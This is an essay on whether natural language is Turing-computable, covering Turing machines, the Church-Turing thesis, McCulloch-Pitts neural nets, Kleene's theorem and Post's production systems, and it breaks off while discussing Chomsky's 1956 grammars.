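# Is Natural Language Turing-Computable? The McCulloch-Pitts Tradition and Its Critics

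## What it means to call a language computable

Natural languages are the ones people grow up speaking or signing, unlike the notations of logic and programming. Much work on them in linguistics, computer science and the philosophy of mind assumes that whatever a speaker knows or does could in principle be computed by a Turing machine, an idealised computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. This assumption comes partly from a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who treated nerve cells as elements of a logical calculus. Critics variously argue that grammar, meaning, conversation or mathematical insight is beyond any such machine. Several of these disputes depend on what "computable" means and which part of language is supposed to be computable.

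### Turing machines

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, compared a person doing sums on paper to a machine with a finite number of conditions, which later writers call states. A tape divided into squares runs through the machine, which scans one square at a time. Each square is blank or holds one symbol. The machine's state and the scanned symbol determine which symbol it writes, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it is in next. Formally, the program is a function δ: Q × Σ → Σ × {L, R} × Q, where Q is the finite set of states, Σ is the finite set of symbols, and L and R are left and right.

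The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* includes a small machine that adds. It represents a number n by n + 1 strokes, so that 11 stands for one and 111 for two, with a 0 between the two numbers. Six rules are enough:

| State | Scanned symbol | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | 1 | 0 | right | q2 |
| q2 | 1 | 1 | right | q2 |
| q2 | 0 | 1 | right | q3 |
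| q3 | 1 | 1 | left | q3 |
| q3 | 0 | 0 | right | q4 |
| q4 | 1 | 0 | right | halt |

Suppose the tape contains 110111 (one and two) and the machine starts at the left end. It erases the first stroke, moves right until it reaches the 0, changes that 0 to a stroke, then returns to the left end and erases one more stroke. Four strokes remain, which stand for three. The rules don't involve numbers, and the symbols could just as well be letters or words. Such a machine could take an English sentence as input and leave "yes", "no" or a logical formula on the tape as output.

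A function is computable if some Turing machine halts with the right output on every input. The definition sets no limit on tape or time, so if no Turing machine computes a function, extra memory will not help. A computable function can still be impossible to compute in practice, since some would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. Machines with several tapes, or with a free choice between moves, compute exactly the same functions as the basic single-tape machine.

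Turing also showed how to write any machine's rules as a string of letters. For example, state number i becomes a D followed by i copies of A, and symbol number j becomes a D followed by j copies of C. One machine's program can therefore serve as another machine's input. Turing used this to construct a universal machine, which reads the description of any other machine and imitates that machine.

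### Decidable and enumerable sets

A set is decidable, or recursive, if some Turing machine correctly answers yes or no for every candidate member. The set of prime numbers is an example. A set is recursively enumerable, which is a weaker condition, if some Turing machine can list its members. If a machine lists the sentences of a language this way, every sentence will eventually appear, but when a string of words has not yet appeared, the list alone may never show whether it is missing or still to come.

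The University of Pennsylvania course notes *Recursively Enumerable Sets* prove that a set is decidable exactly when both the set and its complement (everything outside it) are recursively enumerable. A machine that decides the set can easily be used to list both. Conversely, if both can be listed, one can decide whether a candidate belongs to the set by running the two lists side by side until it appears on one of them, as it eventually must.

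Some sets are enumerable but not decidable. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given machine will ever stop on a given input. Suppose a machine H always solved this problem correctly. Then one could build a machine D that takes the description of any machine M and uses H to determine whether M halts when given its own description. D loops forever if H outputs yes and halts if H outputs no. When given its own description, D halts if and only if it does not halt, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist. Textbooks often credit this problem to Turing, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) traces it to the logician Martin Davis in the early 1950s. Turing's own proof concerned machines meant to print digits forever.

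A Turing machine can still list the halting cases. It runs the first machine-and-input pair for one step, then the first two pairs for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on, printing each pair when its computation halts. Every halting pair eventually appears. No Turing machine can list the pairs that never halt. If one could, a machine could decide whether any given pair halts by running both lists and waiting to see which one the pair appeared on, but the halting problem is undecidable.

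Almost all sets of strings are like this, with no machine that lists them. Every program is a finite string, so we can number the programs, but Georg Cantor's nineteenth-century argument about the real numbers also shows that there are too many sets of strings to number. We can't safely infer anything about English from this. Cooper (2012) complains in *Turing's Titanic Machine?* that, apart from the halting set and its relatives, mathematics offers only the most schematic examples of incomputability.

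### The Church-Turing thesis

Logicians already had an informal notion of mechanical calculation before Turing. They called a method "effective" if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, reaches its result in finitely many steps, and can be carried out by a person using only paper and pencil, with no need for insight or ingenuity. The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can calculate anything that such a method can. The American logician Alonzo Church independently reached an equivalent claim in 1936, from a quite different formal definition.

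The thesis equates an informal notion with a formal one, and Turing thought it could not be proved. He said that "propaganda" suited a closely related claim better than proof. The evidence for the thesis is still good, since nobody has found a counterexample and very different definitions pick out the same functions. Turing also analyzed the human calculator, who can distinguish only finitely many symbols, see only a limited number of squares at a glance, and be in only finitely many relevant states of mind. Given these limits, a finite table of rules captures everything the calculator does. Kurt Gödel accepted Turing's definition of mechanical procedure but doubted that the last limit holds for minds, because a mind in use is "constantly developing" and the number of its states might grow without end. Some later logicians, including Saul Kripke, have tried to turn arguments for the thesis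 into a proof. Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, reply that the premises of such proofs are themselves appeals to intuition.

The Church-Turing thesis implies that if a speaker judges or interprets a sentence by following an effective method, a Turing machine can do the same. It does not settle whether speakers follow such a method, which is the point in dispute. This limit is easy to miss. The philosopher John Searle wrote in 1992 that, given "Church's thesis", it follows trivially that a digital computer can simulate the operations of the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the thesis objects that Church's and Turing's arguments concern human calculation by rote and do not support a claim about simulating physical systems.

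That stronger claim is a separate hypothesis. In 1985 the physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram each proposed a version of it, and a common modern wording is that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any desired accuracy. Copeland and Shagrir place it between a more modest hypothesis, which covers only the functions that physical computing systems compute, and a bolder one, which covers every physical aspect of every system's behaviour. None of the three follows from the 1936 thesis, and nobody knows whether any of them is true. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that a wave obeying the ordinary three-dimensional wave equation can start from computable conditions and develop in an uncomputable way, but it remains open whether those starting conditions are physically possible. Theorists have also designed machines more powerful than Turing's,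 though so far only on paper. Copeland and Shagrir find "not a shred of evidence" that the boldest hypothesis fails in the actual universe, but they still think it premature to call it true.

A brain is a finite physical system, so anyone who accepts the Deutsch-Wolfram hypothesis has an empirical reason to think that a Turing machine could simulate a speaker. But even if we could simulate a speaker step by step, we might still have no method for answering every question about what that speaker would eventually say or accept. Similarly, each step of a universal Turing machine is computable, but no algorithm can determine for every input whether the machine will halt.

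### Why the language has to be unbounded

Any finite set is decidable. There are roughly 10^250 strings of up to fifty words from a vocabulary of 100,000, and some of them are grammatical English. For each possible selection of these strings, there is a Turing machine that stores the selection as a list and checks whether its input is on it. One of these machines has the right list, so the set of grammatical strings is decidable, even if nobody ever finds out which machine it is. The argument would work just as well for a random selection, which suggests that it contains no information about English. It covers every sentence English speakers will ever say, and it also covers conversation if we cap the length of an exchange and pair each possible exchange with a reply.

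Whether a language is computable is a nontrivial question only if the language is idealised as having no longest sentence. Kornai's *Natural Languages and the Chomsky Hierarchy* gives the usual kind of reason for this idealisation. "I have seen Tom" can grow into "I have seen Tom and Dick", then "I have seen Tom, Dick and Harry", and so on indefinitely, because the number of names does not affect whether the sentence is grammatical. No one will utter the version with a billion names, but the linguist claims only that adding names never makes the sentence stop being English.

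Some doubt this idealisation. Kornai's later *Resolving the infinitude controversy* discusses a varied group of languages, among them Dyirbal in Australia and Pirahã in Brazil, that appear to lack recursive devices entirely. ("Recursive" here describes constructions that can apply again to their own results, not decidability.) If a language did have a longest sentence, a lookup table could decide its grammar, and the question of computability would be trivial. But an infinite language can also be easy to decide. A machine with a handful of states and no other memory can check the Tom, Dick and Harry pattern at any length.

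### Four claims about language

People who call language computable may have any of four things in mind, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

One claim identifies a language with the set of its grammatical sentences and holds that this set is decidable, or at least recursively enumerable. Kornai reports that some linguists put natural languages among the simplest sets that a machine can recognise, while at least one critic has argued that no machine could even list their sentences. Treating a language as a set of grammatical sentences simplifies the facts somewhat, since speakers also utter ungrammatical sentences and understand those of others.

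Interpretation is the step from a sentence to its meaning. *Natural Language Semantics and Computability* (Moot and Retoré, 2016) defines semantics as a mapping from a statement to logical formulas, with more than one formula if the statement is ambiguous. For example, "Every student read a book" has one formula on which they all read the same book and another on which they may have read different books. The claim that interpretation is computable means that some Turing machine can take any sentence and produce its formulas.

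Producing a formula and working out what follows from it are separate tasks. In another paper, Kornai describes how semanticists usually work. They translate expressions into a logical calculus, interpret the formulas in models, and only then define truth and entailment. Whether a machine can always decide if one sentence entails another therefore depends heavily on the calculus. Truth tables decide every case in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". First-order logic adds "all", "some" and relations between things, and Church and Turing proved in 1936 that no decision method exists for it. A machine can still list everything provable in first-order logic, so entailment there is enumerable but not decidable.

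First-order logic, itself a small artificial language, shows that some of these claims can hold for a language while others fail. A simple program can decide which strings are well-formed formulas, and interpretation requires no computation because the sentences are already formulas, but inference is undecidable. A machine that only printed the provable formulas one after another would behave computably at every step, yet no machine could decide, for an arbitrary formula, whether it would ever be printed.

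The remaining claim is that a Turing machine could compute what a speaker would say next in a conversation. Since chance may play some part in a speaker's choice of words, a sensible version of the claim is that the machine could compute the probability of each reply. Moot and Retoré point out that passing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, requires analyzing and generating language as well as reasoning and access to knowledge. It does not require a decision procedure for entailment, because people often miss consequences of what they say, and a machine that imitated them would have to miss some too.

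One objection to this claim is that a Turing machine receives all its input at the start, whereas a conversation brings new input at every turn. The computer scientists Peter Wegner and Dina Goldin have raised this objection against the Church-Turing thesis itself, and Aaronson, in *The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine*, dismisses it as a "simple misunderstanding". His dismissal seems justified for a single turn, since one can treat everything said so far as the input and the next remark as the output, and restart the machine with a longer input each time. It is less settled whether this adequately describes the conversation as a whole. Cooper quotes the computer scientist Samson Abramsky, who sees no clear-cut Church-Turing thesis for computation understood as interaction, where the behaviour itself is the object of study.

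### The same outputs by another process

All four claims, as stated, concern inputs and outputs. A Turing machine that classified every string exactly as an English speaker does would make the claim about grammar true, whatever steps it used. Copeland and Shagrir make the general point with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that all change at the same moment. A Turing machine can calculate each new state of the grid, but it cannot go through the same steps because it changes one square at a time, whereas brains, like the grid, do many things at once.

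A psychologist who wants to know how people understand sentences therefore needs more than a proof of computability. Petters and Jung (2024), in *We should only look for the Computational Mind beyond the scope of…*, accept that all programming languages can implement the same computable functions, so they look elsewhere for what distinguishes a good computational model of the mind. Conversely, a critic who shows that speakers do not work through a list of rules one step at a time has not thereby shown that any of those speakers' judgements or replies is uncomputable.

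## McCulloch and Pitts's logic of the nervous system

Turing's 1936 paper concerned a person calculating on paper and didn't discuss nerve cells. McCulloch and Pitts (1943) connected computation to nerve cells in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*. They treated each nerve cell, or neuron, as a device that either fires or stays silent, and showed how to describe networks of such devices in the logic of "and", "or" and "not". The paper has no theory of grammar or conversation, but it matters for language because McCulloch and Pitts thought they had explained ideas and inferences in general, and a brain that reasons by computing would presumably talk by computing too.

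### Psychons and propositions

Warren McCulloch was a neurophysiologist and psychiatrist who had started in philosophy and psychology. In the 1920s he wanted a unit of thought comparable to the atom in chemistry, and he named it the "psychon". According to his later account, which Abraham (2002) quotes in *(Physio)logical Circuits*, a psychon was an event so simple that it either happened or did not. It happened only if its cause had happened, it "proposed" that cause to later psychons, and several psychons could combine into the equivalent of a more complicated proposition. Around 1929 McCulloch noticed that the impulses of neurons seemed to fit this description, because a neuron fires at full strength or not at all. Piccinini (2004), in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*, points out that the only known records of this early project are McCulloch's own recollections.

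McCulloch got stuck on closed loops. If neuron A excites neuron B and B excites A, an impulse seems to be one of its own causes. He had no mathematics for that, but Walter Pitts did. Pitts had left home at about fifteen and attended classes at the University of Chicago without enrolling. He studied logic there with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap and joined the group around Nicolas Rashevsky, a physicist who modelled living tissue with differential equations. In three papers of 1942 and 1943, Pitts worked out a theory of neuron networks that included loops. He assumed that every fibre in a circuit takes the same time to conduct an impulse and pass it on, and he used that as his unit of time. He also posed the problem of constructing a network that shows a given pattern of activity, which he called the inverse network problem.

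None of this involved logic. The joint paper kept the shared unit of time and the inverse problem, but replaced quantities of excitation with individual impulses. Suppose neuron 3 fires exactly when neurons 1 and 2 both fired one step earlier. If N₁(t) stands for "neuron 1 fires at time t", and so on, then

N₃(t) ≡ N₁(t−1) ∧ N₂(t−1),

where ≡ means "if and only if" and ∧ means "and". McCulloch and Pitts call a neuron's response "factually equivalent to a proposition which proposed its adequate stimulus". From there they go on to claim that every mental event is about something, and that the fundamental relations in psychology are those of two-valued logic.

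Piccinini finds that McCulloch and Pitts run two ideas together. The first is that propositions can describe when neurons fire, which follows from the all-or-none impulse. The second, stronger idea is that the firing itself has content, as a thought does, and this does not follow. A logician can write down that a doorbell rings if and only if someone presses the button, but it would be odd to conclude that the bell has thoughts. McCulloch and Pitts give almost no argument for the stronger idea in their 1943 paper. They mention only that one of them reached it long before, by considerations "impertinent to this argument".

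### Five assumptions

McCulloch and Pitts state five physical assumptions, and they were fairly open about how well each one matched the physiology of their day.

| Assumption | What they knew about it | How they defended it |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron fires completely or not at all | Accepted physiology | They took it as given |
| A fixed number of synapses must be active within a brief interval to fire a neuron, whatever it did before | False: a neuron's excitability changes after it fires | Extra neurons in a fixed net can reproduce the effect |
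| The only significant delay is at the synapse | A simplification: impulses also take time to travel | Long fibres conduct fast and slow fibres are short |
| One active inhibitory synapse prevents firing altogether | Undecided by experiment | Nets with partial inhibition give the same results |
| The structure of the net never changes | False: learning alters it permanently | Loops in a fixed net can reproduce the effect |

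Piccinini writes that McCulloch and Pitts admitted the assumption about inhibition was false. In the 1943 paper, however, they wrote only that experiments had not settled the matter.

Most of the defences are equivalence theorems. For any net of the more realistic kind, there is another that obeys the simple assumptions and gives the same results, though perhaps later. Learning is the most interesting case. Suppose neuron 2 can excite neuron 3, but neuron 1 can do so only after it has fired together with neuron 2. A net with fixed connections can do the same. When neurons 1 and 2 fire together, they start an impulse circulating in a closed loop, which then supplies the extra excitation neuron 1 needs to fire neuron 3.

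McCulloch and Pitts did not think that animals learn this way. They held that learning is a lasting physical change, and wrote that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". They argued that the change does not affect which logical relations a net can realise.

McCulloch and Pitts offer no such theorem for the all-or-none impulse or for the common time step, and both are essential. The formulas need a single t that applies to every neuron. Piccinini explains that the assumption about delay let McCulloch and Pitts replace the continuous mathematics of Rashevsky's group with logic.

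### Building a net

A neuron in the model has a threshold. It fires at time t if, at time t−1, at least that many excitatory connections to it were active and no inhibitory connection was. Four small nets are then enough to build all the others that lack loops:

- **Delay.** Neuron 1 excites neuron 2, which has a threshold of one: N₂(t) ≡ N₁(t−1).
- **Or.** Neurons 1 and 2 each excite neuron 3, which has a threshold of one: N₃(t) ≡ N₁(t−1) ∨ N₂(t−1).
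- **And.** The wiring is the same, but neuron 3 has a threshold of two: N₃(t) ≡ N₁(t−1) ∧ N₂(t−1).
- **And not.** Neuron 1 excites neuron 3 and neuron 2 inhibits it, with a threshold of one: N₃(t) ≡ N₁(t−1) ∧ ¬N₂(t−1).

"Not" on its own is harder, because a neuron that fired whenever its input was silent would have to fire with nothing to excite it, which the assumptions forbid. McCulloch and Pitts therefore prove that a loop-free net can realise a formula only if the formula is false when all the inputs stay silent. Adding a helper neuron that fires at every step removes this restriction. The helper excites the output neuron and the input inhibits it, so the output neuron fires exactly when the input was silent. The logician Stephen Kleene supplied such helpers in a RAND Corporation memorandum, *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata* (1951). His helper is either a neuron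 that is already firing when the net starts or an input that the environment stimulates continually.

The first two theorems of the 1943 paper concern nets without loops. One can write a formula for each neuron in terms of the neurons that feed it, then repeatedly replace those neurons with their own formulas. Because there are no loops, this ends with a formula that contains only the input neurons. Conversely, given a formula built with the four operations, one can assemble the net piece by piece, starting from the innermost brackets.

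### Heat from a cold touch

The paper's worked example is an illusion. If a cold object touches the skin for a moment, a person feels heat, but if it stays longer the person feels only cold. Let neuron 1 be the skin's heat receptor and neuron 2 its cold receptor, and let neurons 3 and 4 be the ones whose firing goes with a sensation of heat and of cold. McCulloch and Pitts write the requirements as

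N₃(t) ≡ N₁(t−1) ∨ [N₂(t−3) ∧ ¬N₂(t−2)]

N₄(t) ≡ N₂(t−2) ∧ N₂(t−1).

The heat neuron fires if the heat receptor fired one step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago but not two steps ago. The cold neuron fires if the cold receptor fired in both of the last two steps. Two helper neurons complete the net. Neuron *a* repeats the cold receptor's signal one step late. Neuron *b* fires if *a* fired one step earlier and the cold receptor did not, and it then excites the heat neuron.

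The table shows a cold touch that lasts one step and another that lasts three, with 1 for firing and 0 for silence. The heat receptor is silent throughout.

| Length of touch | Neuron | t=1 | t=2 | t=3 | t=4 | t=5 | t=6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Cold receptor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | *a* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | *b* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Heat sensation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
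| | Cold sensation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three steps | Cold receptor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | *a* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | *b* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| | Heat sensation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| | Cold sensation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The brief touch produces heat at step 4 and no cold, as it should. The long touch produces cold at steps 3 and 4, but then produces heat at step 6, after the object has gone. In the illusion McCulloch and Pitts describe, a longer touch feels only cold. Adding the condition ¬N₂(t−4) fixes this, because the heat neuron then responds only if the cold receptor was also silent just before it fired. Their theorems guarantee a net for the corrected formula too.

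The slip does not affect the method. McCulloch and Pitts did not present the example as a discovery about skin, and they remarked that quite different nets could produce the same illusion. The heat neuron fires in response to either a warm object or a brief touch from a cold one, so nobody could tell from its firing alone which had touched the skin. They thought all knowledge was incomplete in this way, because "or" connections erase the difference between alternative causes.

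### Loops and memory

In a net without loops, an input can affect the output only for a fixed number of steps. A loop removes this limit. Suppose an input N excites a neuron M with a threshold of one, and M also excites itself. Once N fires, M fires at every later step, so M's firing means that N fired at some earlier time. In a ring of three neurons where each excites the next, one initial firing makes each neuron fire at every third step.

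To show why such nets matter, Kleene imagines the nursery-rhyme figure Solomon Grundy burning his hand on a stove on Monday. Without loops, Grundy would need one chain of neurons to keep him off the stove on Tuesday, a partly different one for Wednesday, and so on. If he outlived his longest chain, he would begin to forget his life from the beginning, one day at a time. With steps of half a millisecond, Kleene estimates that remembering something from age ten to age sixty would take a chain of 1.5 × 10¹² neurons. The mathematician John von Neumann estimated that the whole central nervous system has about 10¹⁰.

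M must be silent when the net starts for its later firing to show that N has fired. Otherwise, M might have been firing all along. Kleene proved that a net with no first moment could represent only events of a fixed, limited length, even if it had loops.

McCulloch and Pitts's general theory of loops was the weakest part of their paper. They admitted presenting it "very sketchily". Kleene found it obscure, came across what looked like a counterexample to one of its formulas, and gave up trying to decipher it. Piccinini says it contains errors.

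### The passage on Turing machines

Only one short passage in the paper concerns computation. McCulloch and Pitts state there that if a net has a tape, scanners connected to its input neurons and some means of acting on the tape, it can compute exactly the numbers a Turing machine can. A net with loops but no tape can compute some of those numbers, "but no others, and not all of them". They call this "easily shown" and give no proof.

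The first rule of the adding machine described earlier, which applies in state q1 when the scanned symbol is 1, shows why the claim about tapes should be true. A net can have one neuron for q1 and another for "the scanned symbol is 1". Both can excite an "and" neuron, whose firing triggers the writing and the movement and switches on the neuron for q2. Loops hold the current state while the tape moves. The net then carries out the table of rules, and the tape supplies the unlimited memory. Conversely, a finite net has finitely many patterns of firing, so a Turing machine's table can imitate it.

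Many later writers credit the paper with a stronger result. Piccinini quotes the neuroscientists Koch and Segev, who wrote in 2000 that McCulloch and Pitts had proved their networks capable of universal computation. He objects that McCulloch and Pitts proved nothing about what their nets compute, and that they explicitly said a net without a tape is weaker than a Turing machine. McCulloch helped to spread the error. In a 1948 letter he wrote, without mentioning the tape, that the paper shows such nets "can compute any computable number", and in a discussion that year he said that he and Pitts had been treating the brain as a Turing machine. Lettvin's account of the paper's origins is also unreliable. He says in *Warren and Walter* that neither man knew Turing's paper when they wrote theirs, but their text refers to Turing's machine and his definition of computability by name.

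McCulloch and Pitts thought the passage provided "a psychological justification" of Turing's definition, because any number an organism can compute is computable in Turing's sense, and vice versa. (They also list primitive recursiveness as equivalent to Turing's definition, which is a mistake, because some computable functions are not primitive recursive.) The justification works only if organisms are nets of the kind they describe. Turing's own argument required no theory of neurons, because it started from what a person following rules can distinguish and keep in mind. McCulloch and Pitts started from neurons, so their conclusion about organisms is no more secure than their five assumptions.

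### Kleene's theorem

Kleene set out to determine exactly what the nets can do without a tape. He wrote the work up for RAND in 1951 and published it in 1956. He defined an "event" as any property of the history of a net's inputs, such as "neuron 1 has fired at least once". A net represents an event if some neuron fires, after a fixed delay, exactly when the event has occurred.

The simplest events depend only on a fixed number of recent steps. Kleene builds larger ones with three operations, which require that either of two events occurs, that one occurs immediately after the other, or that one repeats any number of times after the other. He calls the events obtained in this way regular events. If each input stands for a word, the pattern "I have seen Tom, Dick and Harry", with any number of names, is regular because it has a fixed opening, a repeated part and a fixed ending.

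Kleene proved that McCulloch-Pitts nets can represent every regular event. He then defined a broader class of machines, the finite automata, whose parts may have any finite number of states instead of just "firing" and "silent", and proved that these can represent nothing except regular events. So the two kinds of machine have the same power. (Networks whose connections carry real-valued weights are a different matter, and later theorems deal with them.)

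His example of an event that none of them can recognize is an input that fires at every perfect square (steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) and at no other time. Suppose an automaton with ten states could recognize whether its input had followed this pattern so far. Let the input fire correctly up to step 36 and then stop firing. From step 37 to step 48 the pattern is still intact, so the automaton must stay in states that mean "yes". Those twelve steps outnumber its ten states, so it enters some state twice. Since the input no longer changes, the automaton must then repeat the same cycle of "yes" states forever. At step 49 the input should fire but does not, and the automaton is still in a "yes" state. The gaps between squares keep growing, so the same argument applies to an automaton with any finite number of states.

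A Turing machine can handle this because it can keep count on its tape. Kleene explains that such a machine is not a finite automaton, even though it has used only finitely many squares at any moment, because that number is not fixed in advance. The difference between the 1943 brain model and Turing's machine is therefore that the model lacks unlimited memory.

### Von Neumann's reading

Von Neumann gave the boldest interpretation in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a 1948 lecture. He thought McCulloch and Pitts had refuted the common claim that the nervous system does things too complicated for any mechanism, by proving that a suitable finite neural network can realise whatever can be "completely and unambiguously put into words". On this view, anyone who exactly describes an ability that machines supposedly can't have has thereby shown that a neural network could have it.

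The inference fails as he stated it. "Fire if the input has fired at every perfect square and at no other time" is a complete and unambiguous description, and Kleene proved that no finite net fits it. A net with a tape could fit that description, but not every clear description, because a description of a result need not contain a method for getting it. "Answer yes if the Turing machine given as input eventually halts, and no otherwise" is equally clear, but no Turing machine can do it, so no net with a tape can either.

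Two weaker versions are true. First, a net with a tape can carry out any description that is an effective method, but that is the Church-Turing thesis again, and the neurons add nothing to it. Second, a net without a tape can produce any behaviour that depends only on a fixed number of recent steps. Kleene's general construction for this case uses one neuron for each input pattern that should produce a response. With two inputs and three steps, there are 64 possible patterns and so 2⁶⁴ possible behaviours, and there is a net for each behaviour. But such a net is only a lookup table, as uninformative as the stored list of short English sentences.

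Von Neumann saw part of the difficulty. He left open whether the required net would fit inside a real organism and whether every kind of behaviour can be put completely into words. He had no doubt that words could describe any single piece of behaviour, and he called it "logical mysticism" to deny this. He was less sure that they could describe a whole ability. A description of how to recognise triangles with straight sides grows longer and vaguer when it must also cover triangles with curved sides, triangles with gaps, and triangles that appear only as shading. Recognising triangles is also only a tiny part of seeing that one thing resembles another. He suspected that the simplest complete description of that broader ability might be the wiring of the visual brain itself.

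The same could be true of a speaker's grasp of what words mean, but this alone would not put the ability beyond a machine. If the brain were a McCulloch-Pitts net, its wiring diagram would be a finite set of rules, and a Turing machine could follow them even if nobody could summarise them in a grammar or a dictionary.

### Real neurons

But the brain is not such a net, as the model's admirers knew. In the same lecture von Neumann called the formal neuron an oversimplification and noted that much in an organism depends on the chemistry of the blood, which varies continuously. Even the all-or-none impulse does not always work as McCulloch supposed. A nerve that responds to pressure may fire 125 times a second under high pressure and 71 times a second under lower pressure. The rate carries the information and a single missing impulse hardly matters, so it is hard to see which proposition any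 one impulse would express.

Kleene found it biologically implausible that an organism would rely on a single neuron's firing for important information, and he noted that the theory does not account for errors. McCulloch later said that he and Pitts had deliberately made their formal neurons "as impoverished as possible." According to Piccinini, neurophysiologists largely ignored the theory, and McCulloch and Pitts themselves made no direct use of it in their later experimental work.

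Some of that work gave a further reason for doubt. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Jerome Lettvin, Humberto Maturana, McCulloch and Pitts recorded from single fibres in frogs' optic nerves while moving objects in front of the eye. Different fibres responded to different features, such as a stationary edge, a moving edge or a general dimming. The most famous ones responded when a small dark object moved across the view, much as a fly would, but not when the whole background moved.

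This partly fits McCulloch's idea, since the activity of such a fibre corresponds to something like "small dark thing moving here". But he had expected the brain to build complicated propositions out of very simple ones, and in the frog the eye does much of this before any signal reaches the brain. Physiologists later found that most of the retinal cells involved send signals as graded voltages, which two-valued logic does not describe.

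The theorems still hold, because they are about idealised neurons. Von Neumann used the nets in 1945 to describe the design of digital computers, whose components do behave like these neurons, and engineers now call the building blocks logic gates. Finite automata became a standard part of the theory of computation. But the claim that relations among mental events are those of two-valued logic does not hold, and the "psychological justification" of Turing's definition also loses its support.

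This doesn't show that the brain does anything uncomputable. Kleene expected that digital processes could approximate the body's continuous ones, though he thought the continuous ones might be simpler and more efficient. The 1943 nets provide no evidence either way on whether such an approximation could capture everything relevant about a speaker. Piccinini argues that many readers nevertheless took the theory to rest on mathematically proven facts about brains, and that citing the Church-Turing thesis in support of computational theories of the mind became common.

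## How linguistics and cognitive science took up the assumption

Computability came into linguistics from logic, along with a kind of rule that the American logician Emil Post devised before Walter Pitts was born. The nerve nets of 1943 had almost no part in this. A second line of thought, which reasoned from computing machines to minds, goes back to McCulloch and Pitts, though it soon stopped depending on their work.

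### Post's production systems

Between 1919 and 1921, while at Columbia and Princeton, Post tried to turn logic into pure mathematics. As Pullum explains in *The prehistory of generative grammar and Chomsky's debt to Emil Post*, Post treated proof as a way of making new strings of symbols from old ones, whatever the symbols mean. A production system has finitely many starting strings and finitely many rules, which Post called productions. For example, one production takes strings of the forms (P₁ ⊃ P₂) and P₁ and yields P₂. A logician reads ⊃ as "implies" and recognises a standard rule of inference, but the rule can be applied without knowing what ⊃ means.

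Two productions are enough to generate Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it. The starting string is AB1, and the rules are

A P₁ B P₂ ⇒ A P₂ B P₁P₂

A P₁ B P₂ ⇒ P₁

P₁ and P₂ stand for any rows of strokes, and P₁ may be empty at the start. A and B are auxiliary symbols, which can't appear in a finished string. Applying the first rule three times gives A1B1, then A1B11, then A11B111. The second rule then gives 11, which stands for two.

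Post hoped to find a method that would decide, for any such system, which strings it generates. In 1921 he got stuck on some very simple rules. One set works on strings of 0s and 1s. Each step deletes the first three symbols, then adds 00 to the end if the string began with 0, or 1101 if it began with 1. Post could find no general way to predict whether a string would vanish, repeat or grow forever. He came to suspect that no method existed, and tried to prove that instead. Mental illness and rejections by journals delayed him for two decades.

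Post's 1943 Normal-Form Theorem shows that for any production system, there is another that generates the same strings from a single starting symbol, using only rules of the form gP ⇒ Ph. Such a rule removes a fixed string g from the front and adds a fixed string h at the end. The simpler system may need more auxiliary symbols.

Post's second theorem, from 1947, answered a question that the Norwegian mathematician Axel Thue had asked in 1914. Given a list of substitutions that work in both directions, can one always decide whether one string can be turned into another? Pullum's example allows au ↔ en, fo ↔ ga, n ↔ ni, n ↔ nu and ol ↔ us, and he leaves readers to work out whether "genius" can become "fool". It can, by way of genus, gens, gaus and fous. A systematic search will eventually find such a chain if one exists, but Post proved that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

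His proof uses substitutions to imitate a Turing machine. He writes the tape as a string, with the machine's state just to the left of the scanned symbol. The first rule of the adding machine described earlier becomes q₁1 → 0q₂, which turns q₁110111 into 0q₂10111, just as the machine would. After dealing with substitutions that run backwards, he concludes that an algorithm for Thue's question would also predict what any Turing machine will eventually print, which Turing had shown to be impossible.

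One-way substitutions of this kind therefore generate every recursively enumerable set. They generate only these sets, because a Turing machine can list the results of any production system by trying all the derivations in turn. Anyone who tries to describe a language with such rules has already assumed that some Turing machine can list its sentences.

### From logic to grammar

Post never applied his systems to human languages. The logician Paul Rosenbloom suggested doing so in a 1950 textbook, hoping they would reveal the "simple general principles underlying linguistic phenomena" despite all the irregularities. He presented the systems as a promising tool and gave no reason to think that English must be recursively enumerable.

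The linguist Noam Chomsky used Rosenbloom's book as a student and cited it four times, but only for its treatment of how symbols join into strings. He later said he had learned about Post's systems from a 1958 textbook. Pullum thinks Chomsky probably never read Post's 1943 and 1947 papers, though his early grammars "really are just Post production systems", stated less rigorously.

In *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956), Chomsky defined a grammar as a device that produces all the sentences of a language and only these, and he required every grammar to be finite. Since there are far more sets of strings than finite grammars, he concluded that most languages have no grammar, if any set of strings counts as a language, and that for any proposed type of grammar one should ask whether English lies outside its range. He asked this about two particular types, but not about finite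 systems of rules in general.

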